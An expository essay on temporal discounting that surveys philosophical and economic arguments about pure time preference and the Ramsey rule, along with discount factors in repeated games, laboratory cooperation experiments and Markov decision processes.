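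A hundred newborns have a total reproductive value of 100. A year later, 60 of them are alive with a value of 2 each, making 120, and after another year 36 survivors have a value of 4 each, making 144. The total grows by 20% a year, like a deposit earning 20% interest. A lineage that has 100 daughters this year will therefore outgrow one that has 110 next year. This comparison is only about numbers of descendants, and is not a reason to care less about an animal born later.

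Later births are discounted only while the population is growing. If crowding holds the population steady, λ is 1 and early and late births count the same. In a shrinking population, later births count for more. Broome similarly argues that if severe global warming damaged production, or essential resources ran out, future goods could become more expensive than present ones and inflation-adjusted interest rates could turn negative.

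### The compensation that nobody pays

The main objection to the opportunity-cost argument starts from the fact that money, unlike a population whose daughters reproduce without anyone arranging it, grows for a century only if somebody invests it and everyone after them leaves it alone.

Derek Parfit, in *Energy Policy and the Further Future* (1983), accepts that an early benefit can be worth more because people can reinvest it. But people consume some benefits directly. If a new airport destroys beautiful countryside, the public loses the enjoyment of it every year. Nobody could have invested next year's enjoyment at 5%, so returns on investment give no reason to count next year's loss for more than a later one. Broughel (2018), in *The Unsettled Matter of Discounting the Future*, likewise objects that the method treats all benefits as if they were cash.

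Parfit's other example is a policy that may cause genetic deformities. Suppose that 1.31 million would adequately compensate each victim. For a child born today, the government must find the full sum, but for a child born in 100 years, it can invest 10,000 now at 5%. Parfit grants that this is a reason to be less concerned about the later case, but only because the compensation is cheaper to provide. The later deformity is just as bad. If the government will not pay, perhaps because nobody will be able to tell which deformities the policy caused, the lower cost is irrelevant. An analyst who has already discounted the later harm, dividing it by 131, may overlook whether the compensation will be paid.

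Broome thinks Parfit has conceded too much. Extra goods, like next year's wine, bring people less benefit later. If that benefit falls by 5% a year, 1.31 million in 100 years does only as much good as 10,000 today, so the later victim needs a larger payment. Full compensation then has the same present cost for both victims. The costs are equal only if the benefit from extra money falls exactly as fast as the fund grows. If the fund grows by 5% a year and the benefit falls by 3%, compensating the later victim costs about a seventh as much, and Parfit's concession is partly right.

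Parfit and the economist Tyler Cowen argued in 1992 that a positive interest rate shows only that people save too little, and that the best level of saving would reduce the rate to zero. Broome replies that long before the rate reached zero, the extra saving would make people steadily richer, so some discounting of goods would still be correct.

Economists who shaped the official methods have accepted limits too. Bradford wrote in *On the Uses of Benefit-Cost Reasoning in Choosing Policy* (1997) that adding up gains and losses is an unconvincing basis for climate policy if the policy greatly changes who is rich and who is poor and one cannot count on other policies to compensate. Lind and Schuler, in *Equity and Discounting in Climate-Change Decisions*, consider it "highly misleading" to reduce effects on several generations to a single number.

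### When the government can set money aside

The obvious reply is that the government can make the investment itself. It doesn't need a special fund, because paying off debt also relieves future taxpayers. Freeman and Groom describe a ten-year bond that pays £2 every six months and £100 at the end, and costs £92.21 when investors require 5%. A government that discounts at 3.5% values those payments at £104.45, so by its own method it gains £12.24 on every bond it buys back. Other projects should have to meet that standard. By the same method, a government with a rate far enough below the market's could justify nationalising every private industry.

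Freeman and Groom take this as a reason to keep the public rate close to market returns, but not as proof that the two are the same. They recommend basing the rate on social welfare and using market returns as evidence of how high it should be. Of the 109 people they surveyed, 68% favoured basing the UK's rate on society's preferences over time, and 10% favoured basing it on the opportunity cost.

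The reply succeeds when the alternative investment is a real option and would benefit the same people. A water agency with a fixed budget, choosing between two reservoirs for the same town, should reject the one with the lower return. Over a century, more conditions must hold. The sea wall returns about 4% a year, so the fund beats it only if later governments leave almost all of the 5% return invested. If they spend 1.5 percentage points of it each year, the fund reaches 31 million, and the people on the coast would have been better off with the wall. The money must also reach those people, not just the country's taxpayers in general. And the fund must keep earning 5% even though flooding may have damaged the economy that generates its return.

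Market rates may depend on the absence of future people from today's markets. Broome imagines a trust that could borrow against future people's earnings and buy resources for them. The trust would bid up the price of future goods, and interest rates would fall until it had moved a large share of today's resources to the future. Rates would then return to roughly their old level, because technology largely determines them. A government that wanted to take future people's interests into account today would therefore use a rate below the market's.

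Kelleher (2024), in *Temporal Discounting and Climate Change*, defends a use of interest rates that he thinks philosophers have overlooked. People alive now cut their emissions and borrow money to pay themselves for doing so, and later generations repay the loan with interest in return for a better climate. If people in 100 years would pay 131 to avoid some damage, the largest loan they would willingly repay at 5% is 1 today. Discounting at the interest rate thus gives the most that emitters could receive for preventing the damage. That amount is the price of pollution in a bargain that leaves nobody worse off, and calculating it requires no claim about how much future wellbeing matters. Kelleher notes that the correct interest rates are those of an economy in which such bargains take place, which probably differ from the rates we observe. If nobody arranges the loan, the present generation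 either bears the whole cost of cutting emissions or leaves the damage to people who would have paid to prevent it.

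## The view that time alone is no reason to discount

Investment returns can justify counting future money for less, but Parfit and Broome deny that these returns justify counting future wellbeing for less. Many philosophers and economists agree. They hold that a pleasure or pain matters equally whenever it occurs, so discounting must be justified by something other than time itself, such as economic growth, risk or investment returns, which tend to come with time.

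The philosopher Henry Sidgwick held this view in the nineteenth century. The economist Arthur Pigou blamed people's impatience on a defective "telescopic faculty", and in 1928 the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey called pure time preference "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to weak imagination. Lloyd (2021) quotes Pigou and Ramsey in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations* before defending the opposite view. John Rawls, probably the best-known critic of utilitarianism, also saw no grounds for discounting wellbeing merely because it comes later.

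### Why the date should not matter

The basic argument rests on impartiality. Greaves (2017), in *Discounting for Public Policy*, uses the example of curing a headache. If the sufferer's psychology, circumstances and what they deserve stay the same, it is hard to see how the cure could be worth more in one year than in another. The philosopher Simon Caney compares date of birth to race or gender, since being born later makes nobody less needy or less deserving.

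Someone who doesn't share this intuition may feel that it only restates the conclusion. Tyler Cowen starts instead from the principle that a change is good if it benefits someone and harms nobody. Suppose Sarah could live now, with 100 units of wellbeing over her life, or a century later, with 105, and the choice doesn't affect anyone else's wellbeing. The later life is better for her and worse for no one. But a planner who discounts wellbeing at a δ of 1% a year would count those 105 units as only about 39, and so must prefer that she live now.

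Discounting for time alone also causes problems when applied to the past. If the same weights extend backwards, earlier deaths were worse than deaths today, and at 1.5% a year one death 500 years ago outweighs 1,700 now. If instead only the future is discounted and everything up to the present counts fully, people can make choices they know they will regret. In Greaves's example, Ben enjoys every doughnut equally but gives each future day only 40% of the weight of the day before. On Monday he chooses one doughnut on Tuesday, with a weight of 0.4, over two on Wednesday, with a total weight of 2 × 0.16 = 0.32. By Wednesday both days count fully and he regrets the choice, as he could have predicted on Monday. This is arguably less serious than the problem Strotz worried about, abandoning a plan halfway, which Ben never tries to do because he discounts exponentially.

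John Quiggin's *Equity between overlapping generations* shows that, under standard conditions, giving equal weight to people alive at the same time implies giving equal weight to everyone regardless of birth date, and hence a δ of zero. Most of us think a government should weigh a ten-year-old and a seventy-year-old equally. Because lifetimes overlap, the argument extends this to people who are never alive at the same time. Someone born in 1950 overlaps with someone born in 2010, who may overlap with someone born in 2080, and so on.

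One might still discount later years within each life, because people do so themselves. In *Why zero temporal discounting within a life is less plausible* (Marginal Revolution, 2019), Cowen points out that a theory which counts satisfied preferences has to count impatient ones, just as it counts a basketball fan's. He thinks this argument fails across generations, because different people are involved. However, using one rate within lives and another between them has odd results. Suppose a planner discounts wellbeing by 2% for each year of a person's age. A headache on a given day in 2070 then has a weight of 0.25 for someone born in 2000 and 0.82 for someone born in 2060. Cowen concludes in *What is the correct intergenerational discount rate?* that the two rates must be equal, and that both can plausibly be zero.

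Traeger (2012), in *Once Upon a Time Preference*, derives a δ of zero without any ethical premise. Koopmans's theorem, which implies a positive δ, assumes a certain and endless future. Traeger's planner has a finite horizon and faces risk, and dislikes risk for its own sake as well as for the uneven consumption it causes. The planner also ranks lotteries in the same way at every date and places no value on hearing news early if it cannot affect any decision. Together these conditions require δ to be zero. The planner still gives less weight to wellbeing that is more uncertain, so learning more about the future raises its weight. The result depends on the extra dislike of risk, because without it the standard model meets the other conditions at any δ.

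### From a small transfer to the Ramsey rule

A planner who gives all wellbeing equal weight still needs a discount rate for money. The Ramsey rule gives the rate at which moving a small amount of consumption from one date to another leaves total wellbeing unchanged.

Let u(c) be the wellbeing of a person who consumes c, and u′(c) the wellbeing that one extra unit of consumption adds. The planner takes a small amount a from someone today and gives b to someone t years from now. The first person loses a·u′(c_0) and the second gains b·u′(c_t), which the planner multiplies by e^(−δt) if wellbeing itself is discounted. The transfer is neither good nor bad when

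a·u′(c_0) = e^(−δt) · b·u′(c_t)

The ratio a/b is therefore the most consumption worth giving up today for one unit at t, which is the discount factor for consumption:

a/b = e^(−δt) · u′(c_t)/u′(c_0)

Economists usually assume that u′(c) = c^(−η), so that a 1% rise in consumption reduces the value of an extra unit by about η%. If consumption per person grows at a steady rate g, then c_t = c_0·e^(gt), and the ratio u′(c_t)/u′(c_0) is e^(−ηgt). Hence

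a/b = e^(−(δ + ηg)t)

This is exponential discounting at the rate

r = δ + ηg

The rate is constant only if δ, η and g are.

Economists try to forecast g, but η partly reflects a judgement about inequality. At η = 1 an extra pound does half as much good for someone who is twice as rich, and at η = 2 it does a quarter as much. Greaves describes a thought experiment by the economist Arthur Okun in which a planner moves money from rich to poor in a leaky bucket. Suppose one person has £100,000 and another has £20,000. The planner takes £40,000 from the first, but only £10,000 reaches the second, leaving them with £60,000 and £30,000. Someone who judges the two distributions equally good has an η of about 1.2.

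If δ is zero, η is 1.25 and g is 1.5%, the planner discounts consumption at 1.875% a year. After a century, people are about 4.5 times as rich, and an extra unit of consumption does 15% as much good as it does today. Adding a δ of 1.5% reduces that to about 3%. If consumption instead shrank by 1% a year, the zero-δ rate would be −1.25%, and a unit in a hundred years would be worth 3.5 units now. Mintz-Woo (2021), in *A Philosopher's Guide to Discounting*, notes that philosophers have written mostly about δ, even though η usually affects the rate more. At 1.5% growth, raising η by one adds as much to the rate as raising δ from zero to 1.5%.

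A defender of impartiality may also discount the future slightly for the chance that humanity dies out, because that chance affects whether future people will exist, not how much they matter.

Growth justifies a discount only on benefits to people who are actually richer. Tarsney (2017), in *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?*, objects that much climate damage will probably fall on the poorest members of future generations. With η = 1.25, an extra unit of consumption for someone in a hundred years who consumes half of today's average does 2.4 times as much good as it would for an average person today, yet the rule gives it a weight of 0.15. Greaves adds that raising η can therefore reduce the weight of damage to the rich and increase the weight of damage to the poor. The rule also assumes that transfers are small, which Cowen doubts is true of most decisions affecting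 future generations.

### How much should each generation save?

Kenneth Arrow thought that a zero δ would demand intolerable sacrifices from people alive now. A simple model shows why. Imagine a society with no income from work, which lives off wealth K that earns a constant return r. If the discount rate were below this return, saving a little more would do good, and if it were above, saving a little less would. On the best plan the two are therefore equal, and solving the Ramsey rule for growth gives

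g = (r − δ)/η

Wealth has to grow at the same rate as consumption, so the society saves g·K a year out of an income of r·K. The share of income that it saves is

g/r = (r − δ)/(ηr)

At a return of 5%, the best savings shares are as follows.

| η | δ = 0 | δ = 1.5% | δ = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 70% | 40% |
| 1.5 | 67% | 47% | 27% |
| 2 | 50% | 35% | 20% |
| 3 | 33% | 23% | 13% |

When δ is zero, the share of income saved is 1/η, whatever the return. Arrow calculated that people would have to save at least two-thirds of their income, which corresponds to η = 1.5, and called this "an incredible and unacceptable strain on the present generation".

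At η = 1 and δ = 0 there is no best plan. Under the formula, the society should save everything, but then nobody would ever consume anything. Any plan that allows some consumption is worse than another that postpones more of it. Koopmans pointed out this paradox, in which a society postpones consumption forever. The philosopher Joseph Heath uses both the paradox and the heavy sacrifice to defend a positive δ.

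The saving rates in the table are high partly because they leave out income from work. Suppose a third of income comes from capital and the rest from wages, and that new technology raises wages at the same rate at which consumption should grow. Because rising wages will make its descendants richer anyway, the society has to save only enough for its capital to keep pace, which takes a third of the shares in the table. With δ = 0, it saves 17% of its income if η is 2, and 22% if η is 1.5. Partha Dasgupta and others argue instead that η should be higher than Arrow assumed. That also lowers saving, but it raises the discount rate on everything a growing society might do for its descendants.

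Another reply is that the arithmetic is right but doesn't create a duty. Parfit and Cowen both argued that one can value everyone's wellbeing equally without believing that people must produce as much of it as they can. Tarsney compares the problem to global poverty, which also seems to demand more than most people will give. People don't respond to that demand by discounting the wellbeing of those who live far away. An American who will give only a little to charity should still prefer preventing two cases of malaria in Ethiopia to preventing one in Belize, which is closer. Similarly, a generation can decide how much it is willing to give up and then do as much good as possible with that amount, whether the good comes in 100 years or 200.

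Greaves sees a difference between saving for future people and giving to the global poor, because future people will probably be richer than those who save for them, while the global poor are not richer than their donors. This makes the objection about sacrifice stronger against saving. But it is a reason to care about inequality, which η already measures, and doesn't show that a poor person in 2200 matters less than a poor person today.

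Discounting wellbeing also doesn't reliably prevent endless saving. Tarsney imagines someone in Hell who holds a pass for one day in Heaven, which doubles in value each day they wait. If they always wait one more day, they never leave. A discount rate of 51% a day would lead them to use the pass, but not if it tripled in value each day. The same rate would also lead them to prefer one immediate day in Heaven followed by an eternity in Hell to an eternity of mild contentment. Similarly, a δ high enough to stop endless saving can justify present pleasures that do lasting harm.

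Arrow had another reason for a positive δ. According to Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2018), he accepted, perhaps reluctantly, Koopmans's argument that no satisfactory ranking of endless futures can treat all generations equally. But Dasgupta observes that any positive δ, however tiny, would avoid this difficulty, so the argument provides no support for a rate such as 1.5%.

### Partiality towards near descendants

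Arrow also argued that morality allows people to favour those close to them. Critics have often dismissed this defence because they assume the economist's sum must measure how good an outcome is from an impartial standpoint. Kelleher (2017), in *Pure Time Preference in Intertemporal Welfare Economics*, argues that economists need not accept this view of the sum, which philosophers attribute to them, and that a positive δ might be defensible in certain circumstances. The sum could instead represent what present people have most reason to pursue, given their ties to others.

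Mogensen (2022), in *The only ethical argument for positive δ?*, develops this idea as discounting for kinship. He cares more about his wife than about strangers, but does not think strangers have a lower moral status. Similarly, members of one generation may care most about their children, less about their grandchildren, and less again about each later generation.

Kinship does not fade at a constant yearly rate, though. Only the extra weight a relative has over a stranger shrinks, and nobody should give their descendants less weight than strangers. Suppose a stranger has a weight of 1, a child has a weight of 9, and the extra 8 halves with each 30-year generation.

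| Generation | Extra weight | Total weight | Yearly fall from the generation before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 8 | 9 | – |
| Grandchildren | 4 | 5 | 2.0% |
| Great-grandchildren | 2 | 3 | 1.7% |
| Fourth | 1 | 2 | 1.4% |
| Fifth | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0% |
| Sixth | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.6% |

The yearly rate falls towards zero because the total never drops below 1. Even within this pattern, the distance that matters is between generations, not dates. Siblings born fifteen years apart are equally close to their parents, and a parent's tie to a child is the same whether the child is happy at 10 or at 60.

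Parfit used the same point about strangers to argue against justifying a constant δ by kinship. Mogensen applies it to a rate of 1.5% a year, which gives a person 500 years from now 1/1,710 of the weight of a person today. Anyone who justifies that weight by kinship must also be willing to favour one of their own kin over 1,710 living strangers, which he finds excessive. He suggests that the weight should never fall below about 1/500.

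A declining δ makes later generations disagree with earlier ones. In the table, people today give their grandchildren and great-grandchildren weights of 5 and 3, but their children will give the same two groups weights of 9 and 5. Mogensen doesn't think this is irrational, because the decision-makers are different people with different families. Consistency is a more plausible requirement for one person than for a society whose members change over time.

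Parfit also denied that special ties matter when people inflict grave harm. Mogensen answers with the case of a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. Diverting it seems much harder to justify if the one is your own child. His example shows that a tie can make harming a relative worse without making harming a stranger less bad. Tarsney accordingly argues that while a state may owe more disaster relief to its own citizens than to foreigners, its duty not to cause disasters abroad does not weaken with distance.

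Partiality also has limited force because most future people are not our descendants. A Norwegian family choosing between helping Bangladeshis now and in 2150 is probably equally unrelated to both groups, so kinship gives it no reason to favour the earlier one. Mogensen responds by considering what humanity should do together. Suppose two mothers, strangers to each other, can together save two of three drowning children. Each mother has one child among the three, and the third is neither's. Neither mother alone has a reason to prefer the other's child to the third, but together they have most reason to save their own two. Likewise, all living people together may have most reason to favour the next generation, who are their children, over later ones. He admits it is unclear how parents' reasons become reasons for a group that isn't anyone's parent.

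Even on that assumption, discounting by kinship does not resolve Arrow's worry about sacrifice. At a constant discount rate of 1.5%, a benefit of one unit a year forever counts for about 67 units in total. If the weight on each year's benefit never falls below 1/500, the first million years alone count for at least 2,000 units, so concern for the far future could still dominate the decision. Partiality also does not require any particular discount rate. Mogensen holds that people may favour themselves but need not, and that they must favour close relatives to some extent, though much less than they are permitted to.

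Lloyd goes further and argues that nearness in time itself strengthens some duties, including the duty to save lives. In his example, someone trapped in a bunker can stop only one of two missiles. The first will kill 5,000 people in five days, and the second will kill 6,000 people in seventy years. Many people he has asked would stop the first. His explanation is that people close together in time can still influence many of the same events, and that this shared responsibility creates a special obligation like those between compatriots. Such a thin connection may not justify letting a thousand more people die. But Lloyd rejects a constant discount rate. At 1.5%, one life today would outweigh a billion lives some 1,400 years from now, so he too thinks the weight given to future lives must level off above zero.

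Heath argues that responsibility can be divided among generations as it is among towns, which look after their own residents. Each generation might take responsibility mainly for itself and the next one or two, because helping distant people is harder and less certain. Tarsney replies that cost-benefit analysis already includes these costs and uncertainties, so discounting for them counts them twice. With climate change, helping distant generations can also be easier than helping near ones. Even aggressive cuts in emissions would probably do little within 50 years, while modest ones are likely to prevent substantial harm within 150.

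### Respect for the preferences people have

The remaining defence of a positive δ is the democratic argument that people are impatient about their own wellbeing and governments should act on their citizens' preferences, so governments should be impatient too.

It is unclear that citizens want public policy to discount for time alone. Tarsney cites David Hume, who called his own preference for nearer goods an infirmity he would gladly lose. People's private impatience may also differ from their views on public policy. In a 2003 survey by Shane Frederick, which Lloyd discusses, 64% of respondents judged a death from pollution next year and one in a hundred years equally bad. But when asked how many lives a programme would have to save in a hundred years to match saving 100 now, respondents gave a median answer of 324, which implies a discount rate of about 1.2% a year. Lloyd thinks the survey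 supports discounting on balance, because people can regard two deaths as equally bad and still feel a stronger duty to prevent the earlier one. Frederick suspected that merely asking such questions suggests to people that they ought to discount.

Broome objects that future people have no vote, although the decision affects them profoundly. Tarsney objects, more basically, that the democratic argument only changes who must answer the question. If officials have to follow the voters, then the voters have to decide how much weight future people deserve, and their own impatience doesn't settle what they should choose. The economists Antony Millner and Geoffrey Heal doubt that moral argument will ever end the disagreement, and instead propose ways to combine rival theories.

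If a government has a special duty to its own citizens, whatever those citizens think about the future, it has a reason to give less weight to non-citizens, including people not yet born. But that reason applies equally to someone born in 2150 and someone born in 2350. The average weight of the people alive at each date would therefore fall for about a century, as today's population dies out, and then stay level.

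## The view that the factor belongs to the model: repeated games and planning

A planner who values every moment equally may still have to multiply future payoffs by a factor γ below 1, because some of them may never arrive. Game theorists often interpret γ as the chance that two people who meet today will meet again. Engineers and computer scientists also use γ for processes that have no last step, often without any claim about chances or preferences, because it keeps the total payoff finite and makes the best plan easier to compute. In both cases γ is part of the model of the situation and need not reflect any preference about time. However, a γ chosen for convenience can change which plan comes out best, even though it doesn't represent something that could in principle be measured, as the chance of stopping does.

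### Payoffs that may never arrive

Dasgupta and Maskin, in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, describe a blackbird that waits by a raspberry bush for the fruit to ripen. A flock of crows, which also eat unripe fruit, may strip the bush first. Suppose the crows have a 10% chance of doing so on each day that the fruit is still there. The berries then last one day with probability 0.9, two days with probability 0.81 and t days with probability 0.9^t. If ripe berries are worth V to the bird, berries that ripen in t days have an expected value of 0.9^t · V. This is exponential discounting with γ = 0.9, although the bird would enjoy the berries just as much on the tenth day as on the first. In continuous time, a constant hazard rate r gives the factor e^(−rt).

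The weights are exponential only because the hazard is the same every day. If crows come more often as the fruit ripens, the right weights are still the chances that the berries last, but those chances fall by a larger fraction each day. The weights are also not exponential if the hazard is constant but the bird doesn't know its rate.

*Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer* (Yaari, 1965) applied the idea to a human life, weighting the utility of consumption at each age by the chance of being alive to enjoy it. The discount rate at any age is then the mortality rate at that age plus any pure time preference. *On Uncertain Lifetimes* leaves out time preference and uses only the survival probabilities. Someone with no time preference and a 2% chance of dying each year would have a γ of 0.98. Mortality rises steeply in old age, so the survival weights for an actual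 life are not exponential.

Bommier (2007), in *Mortality, Time Preference and Life-Cycle Models*, objects that Yaari's model assumes people are neutral about gambles on the length of their lives. Suppose a person enjoys one unit of utility a year, is sure to live through this year and has an even chance of living through the next. Yaari's model gives next year a weight of 1/2. Now suppose the person dislikes the risk of a short life and values a life by, say, the logarithm of its total utility. A little extra utility then adds half as much value to the longer life, where the total is 2, as to the shorter one, where it is 1. Extra utility next year comes only in the longer life, so its expected value is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 per unit. Extra utility this year comes in either life, so it is worth 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4 per unit. Next year's weight is therefore (1/4)/(3/4) = 1/3, even though the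 person has no time preference. In Bommier's model, people who dislike risk more discount more, so a mortality table alone does not determine anyone's γ.

The same arithmetic applies to a whole society. In his 2006 review of climate economics for the UK government, Nicholas Stern rejected pure time preference but kept a δ of 0.1% a year for the chance that humanity does not survive. This implies a 9.5% chance of extinction within 100 years (1 − 0.999^100), which some critics find implausibly high. Over 10,000 years, roughly the time since farming began, the same hazard would give humanity a survival chance of about 1 in 22,000. Economists have defended much higher rates on other grounds. Read as a yearly risk of extinction, a δ of 1.5% would mean a 78% chance of extinction within a century, and few people who use that figure believe the risk is that high.

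Reading δ as a hazard also means that policy can change it. Halving a constant hazard of 0.1% a year doubles a society's expected lifetime from 1,000 years to 2,000. An analyst who puts 0.1% into the formula as a fixed rate will miss the main benefit of any project that makes extinction less likely.

### How a chance of meeting again sustains cooperation

Game theorists have studied the continuation chance most closely in the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Runestone Academy's *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* uses a version in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. In a single round, a player does better by defecting, whatever the other player does.

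Repeating the game a known number of times does not produce cooperation, at least in theory. If both players know that round 20 is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it. What they do in round 19 then can't affect round 20, so they defect in round 19 too, and so on back to the start. *Reputation and Repeated Games*, a textbook chapter, uses this argument, which game theorists call backward induction.

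The argument needs a last round that both players can see coming. Suppose instead that after every round the game continues with probability γ. Each player cooperates until someone defects, and from then on defects for ever. Game theorists call this strategy grim. If both players follow it, each can expect

3 + 3γ + 3γ² + … = 3/(1 − γ)

A player who defects now gets 5 once, and then 1 in every later round that takes place:

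5 + γ + γ² + … = 5 + γ/(1 − γ)

Cooperating is at least as good if 3/(1 − γ) ≥ 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4γ, so

γ ≥ 1/2

The threat is credible, because a player who expects the other to defect forever gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. It is also the harshest possible threat, since a player can always get at least 1 a round by defecting. So if γ is below 1/2, no strategy can keep both players cooperating throughout. Milder punishments require a higher γ. With tit-for-tat, in which each player copies the other's last move, a player who defects once and then returns to cooperating gets 5 and 0 in two rounds instead of 3 and 3. Defecting once therefore gains nothing only if 3 + 3γ ≥ 5, or γ ≥ 2/3.

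These players may care about every round equally. If they are also impatient, γ is the continuation chance multiplied by their personal discount factor. With a continuation chance of 0.6, a personal factor of 0.9 gives a γ of 0.54, and grim can sustain cooperation. A personal factor of 0.8 gives a γ of 0.48, which is too low.

The folk theorem extends this result. If γ is close enough to 1, any feasible combination of average payoffs can arise in equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than they could guarantee themselves if the others tried to minimize their payoff. In equilibrium, no player gains by changing strategy, even after someone has defected. In this game the players could average 3 each or 1.5 each, or one could average 3.5 and the other 2. Defecting in every round is also an equilibrium, whatever γ is. The economist Jean Tirole called the number of equilibria "an embarrassment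 of riches". A high γ therefore makes cooperation possible but does not imply that the players will cooperate.

### What people do when games end at random

Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan tested the threshold in 1978 by ending laboratory games at random. They told subjects the chance that each round would lead to another, and found first-round cooperation of 19% when that chance was 0.105, 29.75% at 0.5 and 36.36% at 0.895. *Expecting Continued Play in Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Murnighan and Roth, 1983) reported a second experiment, in which the rates were 17.83%, 37.48% and 29.07%, so cooperation did not rise steadily with the chance of continuing. Roth later judged the evidence "equivocal".

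The subjects in these studies had little chance to learn, because they played only one repeated game under each set of conditions, against a computer program. In the 1978 experiment, only the best player won a prize. Later experimenters let people play many repeated games against one another for money. Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2016, published in a journal in 2018) pooled 157,170 choices by 2,415 subjects from 15 papers. It used them to estimate how often people would cooperate in the first round of a game with Roth and Murnighan's payoffs.

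| Chance of another round | First repeated game | Seventh | Fifteenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.105 | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 0.895 | 62% | 69% | 81% |

In the first repeated game, raising the continuation chance from 0.105 to 0.895 increases cooperation by 13 percentage points, close to the 17 that Roth and Murnighan found. By the fifteenth game the increase is 61 points, as people learn to defect when the game will probably stop and to cooperate when it will probably go on.

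The threshold from the grim strategy also matters. By the seventh repeated game, 14% of subjects cooperated in the first round where theory rules out lasting cooperation, compared with 49% where theory allows it. But about half still defected where theory allows cooperation, although they could have done better together. Even at the same continuation chance of 0.875, first-round cooperation ranged from 30% to 86%, depending on the payoffs.

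Dal Bó and Fréchette attribute much of this variation to doubt about the other player. A person who cooperates with a defector gets 0 in the first round, a loss left out of the calculation for grim, which assumes that the other player cooperates. If a player thinks the opponent is equally likely to follow grim or to defect always, then with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, grim is the better choice only if γ is at least 0.6. At 0.6, a player must think it at least 50% likely that the opponent will follow grim, while at 0.9 a 6% chance is enough. Experienced subjects cooperated in 63% of first rounds where grim passed this stricter test and in 20% where it did not. Dal Bó and Fréchette found high rates of cooperation only where cooperating was worthwhile despite serious doubt about the other player.

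In *Facing the Grim Truth*, subjects played against robots that followed the grim strategy, which removed any doubt about how the opponent would play. The best response was to cooperate whenever the continuation chance was above 0.5. First-round cooperation was 9.5% when the continuation chance was 0.1 and 76% when it was 0.7. Subjects responded much more strongly to the continuation chance than people do against human opponents, but about a quarter still defected when cooperating would have earned them more.

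Some of these effects could come from game length, since a higher chance of continuing makes games longer on average. In 2005, Pedro Dal Bó compared games that ended at random with games of a known length that lasted equally long on average. He found significantly more cooperation when the end was random, as theory predicts. Results for other games are mixed, and an experiment on a public good found no difference in the overall level of contributions. People also cooperate in games with a known end much more than backward induction predicts. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that early cooperation in such games depends on the payoffs and the length, which should make no difference if players reason back from the last round.

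### Plans with no last step

Theorists used random endings long before anyone tried them in a laboratory. Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, studied two players whose moves determine both their payoffs and the situation they will face next. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, describe this as the first general model of a game that changes as people play it. Whatever the players did, the game had some chance of stopping at every step, so their expected total payoff was finite. Shapley proved that each player has a best strategy that depends only on the current situation.

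If only one player has choices to make, the game becomes a Markov decision process, the standard model for planning under uncertainty. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, a reward for each action, and the probability of each possible next state. A policy specifies what to do in each state. The mathematician Richard Bellman studied such problems in the 1950s, including the problem of deciding when to replace equipment.

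Consider a workshop with one machine, which is either fresh or worn at the start of each year. A fresh machine earns 10 and is worn a year later. The owner of a worn machine can run it as it is, earning 6 and keeping a worn machine, or overhaul it, earning 3 and starting the next year with a fresh one. Let V be the discounted total that the owner can expect from each state under the best policy. Then

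V(fresh) = 10 + γ·V(worn)

V(worn) = the larger of 6 + γ·V(worn) and 3 + γ·V(fresh)

With γ = 0.9, the solution is V(fresh) = 66.8 and V(worn) = 63.2, and the best policy is to overhaul the machine whenever it is worn.

A computer can find these values by repeated updating, starting from any guess. If it puts zero for both states into the right-hand sides, it gets 10 and 6. Putting those in gives 15.4 and 12, and the next round gives 20.8 and 16.9. The values keep rising towards 66.8 and 63.2. Running the worn machine looks better in the first round because future values are set to zero, but overhauling it looks better from the second round on.

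This works for every γ below 1. Suppose two guesses differ by at most 20 in either state. After an update with γ = 0.9 they differ by at most 18, because γ multiplies all the future values and taking the larger of two options cannot widen the gap. Repeated updates bring any two guesses together, so the equations have only one solution, and updating finds it from any starting point. Mathematicians call an update that shrinks every gap in this way a contraction. Updating converges faster when γ is smaller. In the workshop, 40 updates guarantee an answer within 1 of the true values at γ = 0.9, while at γ = 0.99 it takes 645.

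The discount factor γ also limits how far ahead the plan looks. The sum of all the weights, 1/(1 − γ), is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. If γ is the chance of continuing after each step, this sum is the expected number of steps. Planners call it the horizon. Rewards beyond it still count, but a reward that many steps away has a weight of only about 0.35, and later weights soon become negligible. For a planner to prefer a reward of 2 in 100 steps to a reward of 1 now, 2γ^100 must be above 1, so γ must be above about 0.993 and the horizon longer than about 145 steps. At γ = 0.99, the later reward is worth only 0.73.

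Whether the planner with γ = 0.99 makes a mistake depends on what γ represents. If the process has a 1% chance of stopping at each step, it will probably end before the reward of 2 arrives, so taking 1 now is correct. If the process will certainly continue, the planner gives up half of the possible reward because of a number chosen to make the calculation converge.

Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026), in *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, give an example in which such a planner never finishes its task. A robot stands at position 0 on a line and must reach position 5. A step from position x costs x + 1, so the whole trip costs 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. The robot can also push against the wall at position 0, which costs 1 and leaves it where it is. Pushing for ever has an infinite undiscounted cost, but with γ = 0.9 its discounted cost is 10, while going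 to the goal costs 11.4. The robot keeps pushing unless γ is above about 0.916. Georgiev and colleagues call discounting "a kind of mathematical hack", and argue that it may suit financial markets but is dangerous in robotics, where time and energy have real costs no matter when the robot uses them.

### Long-run averages and Blackwell's link

The main alternative to discounting is to judge a policy by its long-run average reward per step. Running the worn machine earns 6 a year. Overhauling it every second year earns 10 one year and 3 the next, an average of 6.5. An owner who wants the highest average should overhaul it, and needs no discount factor to decide.

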